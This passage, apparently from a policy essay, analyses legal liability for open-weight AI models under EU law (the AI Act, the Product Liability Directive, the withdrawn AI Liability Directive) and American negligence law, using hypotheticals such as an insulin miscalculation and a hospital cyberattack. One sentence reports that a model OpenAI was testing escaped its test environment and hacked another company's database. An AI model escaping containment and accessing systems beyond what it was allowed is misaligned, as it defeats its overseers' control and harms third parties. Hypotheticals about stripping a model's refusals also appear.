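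A developer that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models. Following the Code creates no such presumption, as the Omnibus confirms. The Code is still the most practical guide to what the AI Office expects, and a company that refuses to sign it has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

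Most of the large American signatories already published safety frameworks. The Code may change Mistral's practices more. In 2025 Mistral had published a framework for filtering users' requests but, according to Özcan and colleagues, no tests of what its models could do. Chinese developers have not signed, which is a larger gap because they publish many of the strongest open models. The Act applies to them if they supply the European market, but a fine would have little effect on those with no European business.

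### Measured effects

The best direct test so far concerns medical devices. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) used six years of data on AI device approvals, patents and venture funding to compare the periods before and after the Act's announcement. It found no lasting, statistically significant change, except that average values in the OECD's data differed between EU and non-EU countries.

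This eases the fear that the prospect of the law alone would drive medical AI away from Europe. But it is weak evidence about the effects of the law itself, because the high-risk duties for medical devices will not apply until August 2028. A moderate effect may also not show up in a few years of data. Medical device makers were used to strict regulation long before the Act, so developers of general-purpose models might react quite differently.

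Estimates of compliance costs are higher and less reliable. *The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation* (Bentata and Bouzou, 2026), a paper for the free-market Montreal Economic Institute, cites a 2021 study for the Commission. The study put the cost of a management system for high-risk AI at up to €240,000 for a firm with one employee and €401,000 for a firm with 100, which makes the cost per employee about 60 times as high for the smaller firm.

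The point about fixed costs is sound, but the figures describe the 2021 proposal. The final Act let the smallest firms use a simplified system, and the Omnibus extended this to all small and medium-sized firms, probably including both firms in the example. The estimate is also for high-risk products, so it does not apply to research or to publishing a general-purpose model.

Bentata and Bouzou add that private investment in AI in 2024 was almost 20 times as large in the United States as in Europe. None of the Act's duties applied until February 2025, so they cannot have caused that gap directly. Their evidence that the Act will widen the gap comes from studies of the GDPR, a law with a much wider reach.

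The Act's defenders have no better measurements. Eguiluz and colleagues argue that good regulation is the foundation of innovation, citing the fall in the risk of a fatal accident on a flight from 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million. Aircraft rules partly explain that fall, but aircraft also became more reliable for other reasons, and the figure measures safety rather than innovation. The paper defines innovation as responsible innovation, so a harmful product that the law prevented would not count as a loss. That is a defensible moral view, but it assumes much of what critics dispute.

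### Releases withheld from Europe

Critics often point to products that Europeans received late or not at all, but in the best-known cases, the companies or regulators were mostly concerned with laws other than the AI Act.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch | GDPR: the Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
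| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced a delay in June 2024; iPhones got it on 31 March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | The licence has excluded people and companies based in the EU since September 2024 | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, during a dispute over the GDPR |
| Tencent's Hunyuan-Large | The licence of November 2024 excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea | The licence gives no reason |

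Meta's case matters most for open release. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator objected. The next month it said it would withhold its new model because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta may also have had the AI Act in mind, and it had a reason to make its complaint sound as broad as possible while negotiating with regulators. Tencent's exclusion of Britain also suggests a cause other than the AI Act, since Britain has no such law but has its own version of the GDPR.

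All four decisions came before the duties for general-purpose models applied, so the Act could have influenced them only through companies' expectations. A better test would be a case in which a developer withheld an open model after August 2025, named the duty it could not meet, and released the model once the Commission had changed or clarified that duty. Even then, a licence that excludes Europe is a weak barrier to European hobbyists, who can download the weights from the same site as everyone else, though a European company with lawyers will probably choose a different model.

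## The EU Product Liability Directive and software given away free

The AI Act lets regulators fine developers, but compensation for people injured by a model comes from separate laws. The main new one is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces rules from 1985 and settles a long argument over whether software is a product by defining it as one. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law.

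Open-weight models published before the directive's start date, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, arguably stay under the old rules however many people download them later, because a supplier places a product on the market when it first makes it available in the EU. The directive does not make clear whether each new download counts as a new product.

### What an injured person has to prove

The directive covers operating systems, apps and AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or on a remote server. Anyone who develops a product, or sells one under their own name, counts as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

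A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect, given how the supplier presented it and how people can be expected to use it. Warnings, however many, do not make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. National law cannot cap the amount. The directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money. A hospital could not use the directive to recover the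 cost of repairing its computers after a cyberattack, although a patient injured as a result might have a claim.

Few claimants could prove a defect in a model with billions of weights, so the directive makes the task easier. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the developer has to compile for the purpose. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it malfunctions in an obvious way. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give machine learning as an example of such complexity and do not require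 the claimant to explain how the system works. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

Open weights make some of the claimant's case easier to prove, because her expert can run the same model again. But the developer has no record of what a downloaded copy produced for her, so she must supply that record herself.

A developer can also escape liability with the state-of-the-art defence, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. What the developer knew is irrelevant. The defence looks weak for false answers, which are a well-known fault of language models. It would be stronger for a new kind of failure that no existing test could have revealed.

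### When giving software away is a business

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". According to the recitals, this exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research. Neither contributing to such software nor uploading it to an open repository counts as putting it on the market, unless the upload is part of a business. Releases by non-profit organisations are in principle outside the directive too.

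Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or asks for personal data and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Free supply can also be commercial, and the recitals give as examples products that a company hands out in a sponsorship campaign and products made for a publicly funded service. A university that runs a free translation service on public money therefore cannot assume it is exempt.

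The directive does not mention paid support. A court might well follow the AI Act guidelines and treat a compulsory support contract as commercial. It is less clear how a court would treat a developer who gives the model to everyone and sells optional help to a few users.

The licence matters much less under the Directive than under the AI Act. A hobbyist whose licence forbids some uses has not published open-source software in the strict sense, but is still not liable because they have not placed anything on the market. A company that publishes a model as part of its business is liable even if its licence allows every use.

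### One overdose, four suppliers

Suppose a diabetic woman asks a model to calculate her insulin dose from her blood sugar and lunch. The model misplaces a decimal point, and she injects ten times the correct dose. Her treatment and lost earnings come to €200,000. The same faulty weights could have reached her in four ways.

| Supplier | Who pays under the directive | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
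| A volunteer who posts the weights | Nobody | Little, unless he took money or personal data |
| Heron, which releases them free to sell hosting | Heron if she used the hosted model, and probably if she downloaded it | Whether the free release is commercial, and whether weights alone are a product |
| A firm that builds them into a paid app | The firm, and Heron too if it supplied defective weights commercially | Whether a general-purpose model is defective because it gets insulin wrong |
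| A firm that substantially modifies them and sells the result | The firm, and perhaps Heron | What counts as substantial, and whether an open licence leaves Heron responsible |

A volunteer who trained a model at his own expense and earned nothing from it would owe nothing under the directive to a woman harmed by the model. She could still sue him for negligence under national law, but he probably could not pay.

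Heron, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid hosting. If the claimant used the hosted model, the directive clearly applies. If she downloaded the weights, Heron could argue that the free release was separate from its business, though this would be hard to maintain if it had told investors the opposite. It could also argue that a file of weights is information, which the directive does not treat as a product, and that the file does nothing until another program runs it. No court has decided this point, but one would probably reject the argument because weights have no purpose except to run and the directive expressly treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

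In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that a newspaper was not a defective product because it contained wrong health advice. Its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A court might treat a chatbot's general health tips in the same way. A program that miscalculates a dose is more like a faulty measuring instrument, which can be a defective product.

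The firm with the paid app is liable for the whole product, including any part it got free. If the weights came from the volunteer, the firm alone pays. If Heron supplied them commercially and they were already defective, the patient can claim the full €200,000 from either company. If the app firm had only €50,000 left, Heron would have to cover the other €150,000. Heron's best defence is that the model was safe enough for general use and became dangerous only when the firm chose it for insulin, because the directive protects the maker of a component if the defect comes from the design of the finished product.

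If the app firm pays, it can try to recover the money from Heron. The directive lets small software companies exclude such claims in their contracts with firms that use their software. No contract can limit what either company owes the patient, so the "as is" disclaimer in a typical open licence would have no effect on her claim.

A firm that retrains the weights on medical records and sells the result under its own name is also a manufacturer. Unlike SB 1047 and the AI Act, the directive sets no computing threshold, so a $5,000 fine-tune could be enough to make a firm a manufacturer. The firm can avoid liability as a modifier by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that its changes did not affect. That would be hard to prove, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model.

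It is much less clear when Heron stops being responsible. Under the directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after it released the product, unless the defect comes from a substantial modification within its "control". Control includes authorising or consenting to a modification, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. A literal reading would therefore make Heron liable for faults that strangers add. A court would probably resist that reading because, under the recitals, merely failing to prohibit an addition is not consent, although an open licence does more than that by expressly permitting changes.

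The directive's definition of a substantial modification could give developers another reason not to investigate their own models too closely, the problem Ramakrishnan identified in American negligence law. Unless product-safety law has its own test, a change is substantial only if it alters the hazard or increases the risk and was not foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment. A careful developer will foresee that people may fine-tune away a model's safeguards. If the developer records this in its risk assessment, it could be harder to show that the fine-tuner created a new product, and easier to hold the developer responsible.

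### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Where the Product Liability Directive does not apply, victims depend mainly on national negligence law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had proved the defendant's fault, courts could also have presumed that it caused the harm, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

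The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it in October. The announcement came just after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone accepts that American pressure may have played a part but notes that the proposal was already in trouble.

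Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, defended the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive as simplification. According to Euronews (2025), she said that the EU had proposed many digital rules and should fully implement the AI Act before adding more. Parliament's internal market committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary". BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* reports that the committee feared that outside investors would fund excessive lawsuits and that small firms would struggle with the procedures. The committee also objected that the Commission had relied on hypothetical cases. The same article notes that only 8 per cent of EU businesses were using AI in 2023, but the directive cannot explain that figure because it never applied.

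*Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* (Stieffatre) reports that Axel Voss, the centre-right member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, replied that companies already faced 27 different liability laws. A victim's chances also vary, because states differ on what she must prove and which harms count. Virkkunen answered that states would have applied the directive "in different ways" too (Euronews, 2025), which is true, but they differ at least as much without it.

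Frattone's assessment is more persuasive than either side's. The proposal would not have changed what counts as fault, so it would have placed no new duty on researchers, and companies would still have needed a lawyer in each country. Its withdrawal therefore hurts victims more than businesses. The proposal would have harmed innovation mainly through extra lawsuits, which can matter even when the defendant wins, as DuPont found.

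The argument resumed in October 2026, when Socialists and Greens asked the Commission to bring the rules back. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's reply that national governments had been very reluctant and that existing laws covered some of the same issues. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, objected that victims still have trouble proving fault and causation. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. That would extend liability to work before release, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover unless a company uses the product commercially itself.

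### National laws

Less than four months before the deadline for adopting the Product Liability Directive into national law, Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three of the 27 member states had finished. Hungary had rewritten part of its Civil Code, Croatia had amended its law on civil obligations, and Lithuania had passed an act that takes effect on 9 December. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

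Germany has since replaced its product liability act, and the new law applies from 9 December (Hesse, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden will probably be a few weeks late, because the new act that a parliamentary committee backed in November would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive binds governments rather than companies, so an injured Austrian generally cannot rely on it against a private developer until Austria passes its law.

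Member states may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it. One exception is the state-of-the-art defence, which Finland excludes and Germany keeps for almost all products. The diabetic woman's claim over an unforeseeable fault might therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for presuming a defect, but Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this.

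Nobody can yet measure the directive's effect on open release. The Commission must report on the directive by December 2030, including its costs, its benefits and whether companies can get insurance. The insurance market could give an earlier sign. If insurers refuse to cover companies that publish model weights, some of those companies may stop publishing them.

### Whether the right party pays

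The directive protects open research well. As long as her project stays outside any business, a student can publish a new training method, or the weights of a model she trained with it, without needing a lawyer or becoming liable to everyone who later builds on her work. The firm that turns her model into a medical product knows how the product will be used, can test it for that use and can insure against mistakes.

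But the firm may not be able to prevent the harm cheaply. Suppose 200 firms use the same faulty model, and each could guard against the fault for €100,000, while the original developer could fix it once for €2 million. Leaving the work to the firms would cost €20 million in total. They could pay the developer to fix the model, but each would prefer that the others paid. If the developer is also liable, it has a reason to fix the model itself.

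An essay in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, warns that extending liability to software could halt the growth that software has brought to the American economy. It recommends letting AI companies and their customers divide the risks by contract. A reader replied that injured strangers have no contract, and that a developer can invest in safety much more easily than they can. The reply is convincing in Heron's case but not in the volunteer's, because the volunteer has no revenue to pay for safety work or compensation.

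The directive's exclusion depends on whether a model was released for a commercial purpose, regardless of how dangerous the model is. This distinction is sensible because almost anyone who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is running a business. It would fail if a wealthy foundation published a powerful model without a commercial purpose, because the foundation would have the same protection as a student.

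Developers outside the EU are a more immediate problem. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. But someone who downloads a Chinese model's weights directly has no importer to sue, and the AI Act exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from appointing a representative. Gomes expects the directive to cover cloud providers and sites that host models. However, a distributor is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

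Gomes calls the directive a "partial but meaningful governance lever" and accepts that liability leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. Even commercial developers may owe nothing when a criminal uses their models. If an attacker uses Heron's weights to shut down a hospital and a patient is injured, the patient would have to show that the model lacked the safety the public can expect. The directive counts foreseeable misuse only if it is "not unreasonable", such as a mistake by a distracted worker or a child, and an attack on a hospital would hardly qualify. The patient might have a better claim against the maker of the hospital's software, because weak security can be a defect and the attacker's crime does not reduce the maker's liability. So although the directive gives Heron a reason to make its model calculate insulin correctly, it gives the company little reason to remove the model's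 ability to hack.

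## American injury law and the developer who gives a model away

The EU directive settles whether software is a product, but no American statute does. State injury law determines who pays, and judges are now applying it to AI in lawsuits over chatbots that companies run on their own servers. Those cases are also relevant to published weights, though less than the headlines about the cases suggest.

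### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after sending messages about suicide to chatbots on Character A.I., an app for creating and talking to artificial characters. Garcia alleged that he had become obsessed with the chatbots. She claimed that the app was defectively designed and that its maker was strictly liable. The company replied that strict product liability covers tangible goods, not software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

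In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design, but not where it lay in the ideas or expression the app contained. Under that distinction, a missing age check could count as a product defect, but a character's opinions could not. Futurism quotes her as saying that the defendants, who also pleaded free speech, had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

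Conway's ruling on Google matters most for developers whose models other companies build on. The suit alleged that Google employees developed the underlying technology before leaving to found Character Technologies, and that Google supplied cloud computing. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway found that these allegations supported the theory that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. American courts usually don't hold the maker of a sound component liable when someone else builds a faulty product with it, unless the maker helped build that product. A developer that posted its weights online and never spoke to the app's builders would be in a safer position than Google.

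The Garcia ruling is a weak precedent. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) took Garcia's allegations as true, as it had to at that stage. Ramakrishnan reports that Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones, so no jury weighed the evidence.

The family of Adam Raine, another teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and plaintiffs filed seven more complaints against the company on a single day that November. In December the executor of a woman's estate alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her son's delusion that she was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. In several of these complaints, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to beat a Google launch by a day. OpenAI says that it tested thoroughly and took reasonable care. *Addiction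 Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope or may start a wave of suits that destroys the industry, and settlements leave that question open.

All the companies on Ramakrishnan's list of suits, including xAI, host their chatbots. None of the suits includes a claim over downloaded weights, so the law on open release has to be worked out from general principles.

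### One attack, taken step by step

Suppose an attacker downloads a model from Heron, the imaginary developer, spends $5,000 removing its refusals and uses it to lock a hospital's computers. The attack delays an operation, injuring a patient, and costs the hospital $8 million in repairs and cancelled treatment. The patient and the hospital both sue Heron for negligence.

They must show that Heron owed them a duty of care. People whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury normally owe such a duty to anyone they might hurt, but judges make exceptions for policy reasons. A car dealer, for example, need not check that customers have driving licences. But Florida's supreme court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against its theft and criminal use. A model that can break into networks falls somewhere between a car and anthrax, and whether its developer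 owes a duty may depend on how good the model is at breaking in. Andrew Ng holds that only the makers of applications should be liable, a view Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible.

A court could find that Heron was careless to release the model at all. Courts have said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to take, however good the warnings. A jury would ask whether Heron had tested an altered copy of its model, whether it had tried hosted access first, and whether the benefits of publishing justified the risk. Marginal risk is therefore part of the evidence. Ramakrishnan expects that once models with hacking skills are common, publishing another may often be the right decision, because it could help defenders more than attackers.

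Causation is harder to prove. The developer has logs for a hosted model but no record of how a downloaded copy is used, so the hospital may need the police to find the attacker's computer. Even then, it must show that the attack would have failed without Heron's carelessness. Suppose such attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time with Heron's model and 5 per cent with the best older open model, which the attacker would otherwise have used. Half of the successful attacks would have succeeded anyway. Courts normally require a probability above 50 per cent that the carelessness caused the harm, so every victim would lose, although Heron had doubled the number of successful attacks. If the older model worked 4 per cent of the time, the probability would be 60 per cent and every victim could recover in full.

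The probability that a successful attack would have failed without the new model is 1 − *g*/*k*, where *k* is the success rate with the new model and *g* the rate with the next-best tool. This is below one half whenever *k* is less than twice *g*, so a series of releases, each less than twice as effective as the last, could multiply attacks many times without making any developer liable.

Courts are often less rigid than this. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency towards people who have strong evidence that an AI developer was careless. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not tell which company had made a harmful drug, and California's supreme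 court let her claim from several manufacturers according to their market shares. That approach would be hard to apply to AI, because the companies had all made the same drug, whereas models differ greatly in what they can do. Download counts are also a poor guide to how often a model is used in attacks.

Heron would blame the criminal. That defence fails if the release was careless because such a crime was likely, so it adds little to the arguments over duty and care. The same applies if Heron blames whoever removed the model's refusals, since everyone in the industry knows that removing them is cheap.

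Heron's licence probably offers the model "as is" and disclaims all liability. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, explains that since the mid-1990s American courts have mostly deferred to such terms where software causes only financial loss, leaving victims with little or no remedy. But a licence is a contract, and neither the patient nor the hospital agreed to this one. The licence would matter if the hospital had downloaded the model itself and the model had then deleted the hospital's files.

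The hospital's biggest obstacle is that negligence law seldom compensates people for losing money unless they were also injured or their property was damaged. The patient can claim for her injury, but the hospital may have to bear the cost of cancelled treatments and staff time, and it could have trouble proving that locked files are damaged property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's supreme court refused a remedy for unwanted electronic access that did no damage. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill part of this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents that commit fraud or other crimes on their own. But he would not impose general liability for enabling financial crimes, and in the hospital's case a human gave the orders. Most cyberattacks cause financial loss rather than injury, so even this reform would leave much of the damage from open weights uncompensated.

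### Why product liability fits open release badly

Ramakrishnan gives several reasons to doubt that Heron's weights are a product, even if a chatbot is one. If the weights were a product, the victims might not have to prove negligence.

American product liability law covers goods sold or distributed commercially. That includes free products handed out to promote a business, so it arguably covers a company that gives model weights away to attract customers for its hosting service. It almost certainly doesn't cover a volunteer's release with no commercial motive, and neither does the EU directive. Courts could extend product liability to the volunteer, but because it applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, it would then also cover a hobbyist who put the volunteer's model into a free app.

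The rules also concentrate on how a product was designed. Jurors in California compare a design's risks with its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. That test makes sense for a written instruction telling a chatbot to please its users, but much less for weights, which are set by training rather than designed by a person. It hardly applies if the complaint is that Heron tested too little or gave a well-designed but dangerous model to everyone. Courts in some states instead consider whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. In a 1998 case about fertiliser made into a weapon, a federal appeals court dismissed the victims' claim because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. The hospital would do no better on that test, since Heron's model did what the attacker wanted.

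Product liability also does not apply if nothing reaches the public. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and hacked into another company's database. Nobody had sold or distributed the model, but negligence law could still apply.

Courts have not even settled whether software is a product. A Missouri court has called a ride-hailing app a product. In California, a state judge decided that social media platforms are not products, while a federal judge decided that some of their features are. Ramakrishnan is open to treating models as products but thinks that negligence must be the main basis for liability. To help victims who cannot find out what went wrong inside a company, he would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's plainly flawed behaviour, such as encouraging a suicide. That could help someone harmed by an unaltered copy of Heron's model,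 but it would do little for the hospital, because the attacker had removed the model's safeguards.

Legislation could change some of this. The AI-LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. Another proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm "to users", and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty. This wording would not help the hospital, because it was not a user of the attacker's copy. California already bars defendants from escaping liability by blaming an AI system's autonomy, but they can still blame a human criminal.

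### Costs and benefits that fall on other people

Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. In negligence cases, he says, courts look for a precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may be none if a model's danger arises from behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the decision to release a model careless. A company that argued nothing could have made its model safe would give the jury a reason to think it should not have released the model, and perhaps a reason to award punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. His reply is particularly strong for open weights, because a jury can point to one irreversible decision.

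His main objection to strict liability is that it ignores benefits a developer cannot capture. Suppose publishing Heron's model would bring $300 million of benefits in research, cheaper software and better defences, and $50 million of expected harm. Heron would receive $20 million of the benefits. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $30 million by publishing, so it would keep the model closed and the world would be $250 million worse off. Under negligence, a jury that understood these figures would find the release reasonable, and Heron would owe nothing. The objection applies to any general-purpose model, but it is strongest for one whose developer gives it away.

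Shavell and Weil would solve the problem with subsidies for activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not stop developers from removing useful abilities that might lead to lawsuits, and that no agency could price each ability separately. Publishing weights is a single event, which should make it easier to subsidise than millions of individual answers. But somebody would still have to estimate the $300 million, and there is too little evidence on what open models are worth to do that. A jury deciding a negligence case would have the same problem, with fewer experts to help.

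Strict liability could instead cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. The boundary is hard to draw in hacking, because fixing a flaw in code and exploiting it both start with finding it. Courts are also reluctant to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common, so each dangerous open release would make the rule harder to apply to the next one.

### The legal advantage of leaving no records

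A developer's expected liability is the chance of harm, times the chance that victims trace it to the developer's model, times the damages. Ramakrishnan points out that this can reward the riskier form of release. Suppose that an attack would cause $1 billion in compensable harm, and that hosting the model is a reasonable choice but publishing it is not.

| | Hosted | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
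| Chance of an attack | 1% | 3% |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $30 million |
| Chance of tracing it to the model | 80% | 10% |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $8 million | $3 million |
| Expected payment under negligence | Nothing | $3 million |

Under strict liability, Heron would save $5 million by publishing the model instead of hosting it, even though publishing triples the chance of harm. Publishing is cheaper whenever it reduces the chance of tracing an attack by a larger factor than it raises the chance of harm, and here it reduces the chance of tracing by a factor of eight. Under negligence, hosting is cheaper, because a careful host owes nothing even when the victims can trace the attack.

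That depends on juries judging correctly. If they wrongly blamed the careful host one time in five and the careless publisher nine times in ten, hosting would cost $1.6 million and publishing $2.7 million. If they blamed the publisher only half the time, publishing would cost $1.5 million and would again be slightly cheaper. Nobel and colleagues' worry that the most irreversible release may carry the least legal risk therefore still applies under negligence, though less strongly. A difference of a few million dollars would seldom decide what a company does with a model that cost $200 million to train, but it would still be an incentive in the wrong direction, and that incentive grows with the size of the possible harm.

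Punitive damages could offset the low chance that victims trace an attack. If they trace one in ten, making the developer pay ten times the harm would raise its expected payment under strict liability to the full $30 million. But the award would be $10 billion, which few developers could pay, and courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

The developer also partly controls the chance of tracing. Suppose Heron could put a hidden mark in its model that raised the chance from 10 to 40 per cent. The mark would help the police, but under strict liability it would raise Heron's expected payment from $3 million to $12 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would not have this reason to leave the mark out.

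Tests create the opposite problem. Ramakrishnan warns that plaintiffs can use a developer's own findings, which matters most under negligence. If Heron published its model despite a test that had revealed a danger, a jury might even add punitive damages. Strict liability thus gives developers a reason to avoid evidence of what caused the harm, while negligence gives them a reason to avoid evidence of fault. Nobel and colleagues treat a system's operating records and its weights as separate components, which a developer can open or close independently. A company afraid of lawsuits might publish the weights and keep the records private, which would leave safety researchers with less than they want but wouldn't hinder attackers, who need only the weights.

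### Gifts and research

Heron's weights are free, and many programmers assume that a gift should carry no liability. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces this idea to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits and that courts have since discredited. A charity that carelessly injures someone now has to pay damages like anyone else. Unlike the shield that Illinois considered, which would have required developers to publish documents, this immunity would require only that they give the model away.

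Choi compares donated code to donated food and blood. The common law gave donors no special protection, and legislatures later created limited safe harbours. His view is unusual even among supporters of software liability. A 2024 review of the legal literature found no article that favoured extending liability to open-source developers, and the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy said that responsibility should not fall on someone whose free component ends up in a commercial product.

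Negligence suits may do little good against volunteers who give software away. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers, as an unpaid hobby. Strangers using false names spent months winning his trust and pressing him to hand over the project, and in January 2023 he gave one of them the power to change the code. A year later that person added a hidden way into any computer that ran it. Another volunteer noticed by chance before the new version spread widely. If it had spread, a negligence suit against Collin would have compensated almost nobody, and the threat of one might have led him to abandon the project earlier. The principle that giving something away doesn't protect the giver from liability is much more useful against a company that releases a model for strategic reasons and can afford to test it.

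In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) also argues for applying the same rules to open and closed models, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict criteria. He is a former lawyer for Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes open models, and he thinks there is little evidence that such models benefit society more than closed ones. Much of his argument concerns copyright and privacy, where the alleged wrong happens during training and releasing the model openly doesn't excuse it. Equal treatment is harder to apply to misuse, because a duty to monitor users would in effect ban open weights. A general duty of reasonable care is a better rule for both kinds of model, because it can require more testing before an irreversible release and more monitoring of a hosted model.

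Atkinson's safe harbour would protect the doctoral student better than Choi's approach or Ramakrishnan's. Under ordinary negligence she would probably win any lawsuit over a small research model, but she could not afford to fight it. The safe harbour's criteria would need an upper limit on what the model can do, or a wealthy foundation could claim the same protection, as it could under the EU directive.

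### Insurance

A small developer, such as a student or a start-up, would normally buy insurance against a rare but ruinous lawsuit. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who studies suits over false and damaging statements by chatbots, warns in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that AI companies may be unable to get any. Each claim is expensive to defend even when the company wins. The richest firms can cover their own losses, but new competitors may not be able to, so liability could protect the incumbents. Volokh also gives the usual counterargument, that courts have accepted this drawback in other industries because the threat of lawsuits pushes inventors to make their products safer. He considers the choice difficult.

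Published weights are harder to insure than the hosted chatbots he has in mind. An insurer could require a host to keep logs and to fix or withdraw a model after the first claim. With open weights, claims could continue for as long as copies exist. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's supreme court gave a similar reason for not holding makers of non-defective components liable, saying they could not insure against the unknowable dangers of every product that might contain those components. A developer without insurance might withdraw from the market, as DuPont did.

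Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different AI harms need different rules, and that liability should depend partly on what insurance is available. For open weights, that might mean stricter liability for predictable faults in a commercial model, such as recommending a wrong insulin dose, than for crimes strangers commit with it. But if developers were excused from liability whenever insurers refused to cover a release, the approach would favour the most dangerous models, because a refusal is evidence that the risk is large or unknown.

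### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability for the largest disasters, where no insurer or developer could cover the damage. Under strict liability, a developer that would go bankrupt after any such disaster has little reason to pay for extra precautions. Negligence gives it a reason, because those precautions might persuade a jury that it was not at fault. His example is a developer worth $5 billion and a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The table also shows what the developer could expect to pay if victims always traced the harm and always won.

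| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total cost | Expected harm |
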